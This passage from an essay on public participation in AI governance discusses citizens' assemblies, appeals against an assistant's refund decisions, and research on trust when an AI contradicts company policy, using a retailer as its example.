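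McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, warn that regulating the content of AI constitutions runs into the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Making the council's choice a condition of government contracts avoids a direct order to developers, but courts might still object. The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, moves further from existing institutions. She calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI developers and national governments. That would prevent a sponsor from controlling the result, but it leaves open who would make a developer obey.

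A company could copy the council on a small scale. The retailer might draw ten staff and ten customers by lot, give them a day with people from finance and support, and let them choose among three workable refund policies. The panel could also have the right to reject all three, so that it isn't limited to the options it is given.

### Contesting and revising the result

Even a perfect panel can't include people who are affected only after it meets, such as a customer who misses a deadline months later. These people can take part in the decision only by challenging it. Abiri asks for a "credible second look", meaning an accessible way to object, an impartial reviewer, and a remedy that can correct the rule as well as the individual result.

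At the retailer, a person who hadn't seen the assistant's answer would review the case. If the customer in hospital won, she would get her refund and the company would add an exception for emergencies, which it could do most quickly by editing the prompt. Abiri accepts that explaining every output may be impossible. He suggests publishing stable principles in plain language and sending people short written reasons when a decision seriously affects them.

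Appeals cost money to review, and the customers who make them tend to be persistent and articulate. A retailer whose staff once favoured fluent writers could bring the same bias back through its complaints desk. It could limit this by searching its records for similar cases whenever an appeal succeeds, and paying those customers too. If that is too expensive for a small retailer, a simpler policy with fewer refusals could cost less than a fair appeals process.

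The reviewer's independence also matters, because a manager who earns a bonus for keeping refunds low is a poor judge of whether the assistant refused too many. According to a LawAI commentary, Nathan Darmon and Tom Reed have pointed out that no independent outside body settles disputes about what an AI developer's constitution means. Most companies have no such body for their assistants either.

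### Trust when the assistant contradicts company policy

Companies often hope that consulting people will make them trust the system. Ghasemaghaei (2026), in *When Talk and Walk Diverge*, studied another influence on trust, whether an AI system does what its organisation says it does. Ghasemaghaei gave 349 employees a hiring scenario to test the effect of a recommendation that contradicted the firm's stated hiring policy. The contradiction made employees feel more strongly that the organisation had broken an unwritten bargain. This feeling lowered their trust in the system's integrity and made them less inclined to rely on its recommendation.

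When people thought they could see into the system more clearly, their trust was more likely to lead to reliance, but they also reacted more strongly to a broken promise. In a later analysis of the same data, which compared a policy that put performance first with one that emphasised diversity and inclusion, contradicting a policy with strong moral language caused a bigger backlash. A retailer that advertises its "deep care for every customer" may therefore lose more from a harsh refusal than one that only states its deadline.

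The study recorded reactions to a scenario, and people who work with a system every day might get used to its lapses or become angrier about them. It also measured trust, which differs from legitimacy. If a shop openly refused every late return and its assistant did the same, the shop would pass this test of consistency without giving anyone a say. A legitimate decision can also lose people's trust if the assistant carries it out badly. Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean the public's belief that power is rightful, which is closer to something a survey could measure, but people can hold that belief about a company that has misled them.

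Consultation can even create the kind of contradiction that Ghasemaghaei studied. Suppose a panel of staff and customers chose part credit, and the company trained its assistant accordingly but left the old deadline on its website. The assistant would then break the stated policy every time it followed the panel's choice, and some staff would reasonably conclude that it was malfunctioning. The company should change the written policy on the day it deploys the new model and explain who made the choice.
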